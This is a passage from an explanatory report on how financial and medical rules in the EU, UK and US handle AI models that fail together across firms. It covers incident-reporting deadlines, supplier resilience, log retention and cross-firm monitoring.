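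US bank regulators came close to requiring such a measurement in 2011. In guidance on model risk, they warned that shared data, assumptions or methods could affect several models at once, and told banks to assess the risk of their models as a group as well as individually. In April 2026 they replaced it with guidance that leaves out generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these are new and changing rapidly. The lender's scoring model would therefore fall under the new guidance, but its two language models would not. A US bank would still have to manage the language models' risks under its general controls.

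### Rules on suppliers, fallbacks and records

The strictest rules on fallbacks come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms must have continuity and recovery plans for their technology and test those plans at least once a year. They must also keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider whether a contract would make them too dependent on one supplier, and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical work. In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical, which brought them under direct EU oversight.

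These duties suit concentration failures well. A lender that followed them would know which suppliers it depended on and could keep working if it lost one. But the register would not show that two suppliers' models had learned the same mistake, and a continuity plan helps only if someone knows it is needed.

The UK has a similar but smaller regime. Wraight reports that the Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and that regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026. All four sell cloud services, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models. Breeden said in the April letter that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. The regime concerns the resilience of services, so a model that gave prompt but wrong answers would not fit it well. Firms remain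 responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for supplier failures.

The rules contain fewer requirements for reviewing past decisions. The EU AI Act requires operators to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, although financial rules may require longer. The first borrowers who should have been refused start missing payments at about six months, so a lender that kept its logs only for the minimum period could delete them just as evidence of a failure appeared. Neither the AI Act nor DORA imposes a general duty to reopen decisions made while a model was failing, but consumer, discrimination or administrative law, or a court, may require it.

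The AI Act requires the maker to correct, withdraw or disable a system that doesn't comply with the law. It doesn't require anyone to check whether a correction has made the system's errors more like those of other models. The rules for pre-approved changes to medical devices don't require this check either.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Since or from |
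|---|---|---|---|
| EU DORA | Financial firms, to their regulator | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI, to national authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and the most widespread or disruptive incidents | December 2027 for most listed uses |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
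| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced AI, to the state | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The deadlines are hard to compare because they apply to different events. A bank can report an outage before anyone understands it, so a limit of a few hours is reasonable. An AI developer may need days to find out whether its model caused some harm. But slow reports are harmful when other operators use the same model. If a second lender had the payslip fault and heard about it only after 15 days, it would wrongly refuse about 10,500 people in the meantime.

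The state laws would not help that lender anyway. California's law covers events such as catastrophic harm, or injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. A model mistaking weekly wages for monthly ones is far less serious. Developers also report to the state, so a lender would learn of a problem only if the state or the developer chose to warn it.

Even the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident might not cover the payslip fault. The definition includes deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongly refused loan would count if the refusal were illegally discriminatory, but perhaps not if the model had merely misread a document.

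### Official guidance on AI incidents

Official guidance goes further than the law, but operators don't have to follow it. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US standards agency NIST recommends making someone responsible for switching off AI systems that don't perform as intended. It also recommends plans for when a supplier's data or AI fails, and procedures for responding to unforeseen risks, which are particularly relevant to coordinated failures. However, it gives little guidance on how to confirm such a failure or choose among several models that may all be wrong.

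The more practical guidance tends to focus on security. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, after two tabletop exercises with companies and other agencies. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement in May 2026 that told financial firms to be able to respond to and recover from disruption quickly. In November, UK regulators published more detailed advice on AI and cyber risk, which Financial News describes as non-binding (*UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

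Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. They cover testing, incident management and oversight by senior managers. An operator could use them as a checklist, but would have to add its own tests for errors that its models share.

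### Does anyone have to compare firms?

Some rules require authorities to combine reports from different firms. Under DORA, the European supervisory authorities must publish a yearly report on major technology incidents at financial firms and issue warnings where needed. Under the AI Act, national authorities will have to pass reports of serious incidents to the European Commission. Starting in 2027, California must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents reported to it.

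All of these depend on a firm recognising and reporting a failure, and many coordinated failures would be too small to report. Under DORA, one test for a major incident is whether it affects more than 10% of the clients who use a service. If 20 lenders each wrongly refused an extra 0.3% of applicants, each would be far below that threshold. Even the payslip fault, which wrongly refuses 7% of one lender's applicants, would fall below it, although other criteria, such as cost, might still make the fault reportable.

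Regulators can look for problems across firms without waiting for reports. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms, and Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* describes problems the FCA detected at more than 200 companies. In July, the Bank started a forum where regulators and firms with access to the most advanced models share information, mainly about cyber risks. These efforts show that regulators can find weaknesses common to many firms, but they would also need data on the firms' decisions to find a silent failure.

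Medicine has a longer tradition of pooling reports. Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury, and the agency keeps the reports in a public database, which could be used to spot the same fault at several hospitals. But many of the predictive models in hospitals' record systems, including the sepsis model that alarmed many nurses in 2020, have not gone through FDA review as devices.

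None of the rules discussed here requires anyone to compare firms' decisions on similar cases, although a regulator could use such comparisons to find an error too small for any single firm to notice. In a fairly simple first attempt, each lender could send its regulator the daily number of applications and refusals, broken down by type of applicant and by the models used. These figures need not identify any borrower. The regulator could use them to decide which lenders should check a sample of files by hand, though the figures alone would not prove that the refusals were wrong.
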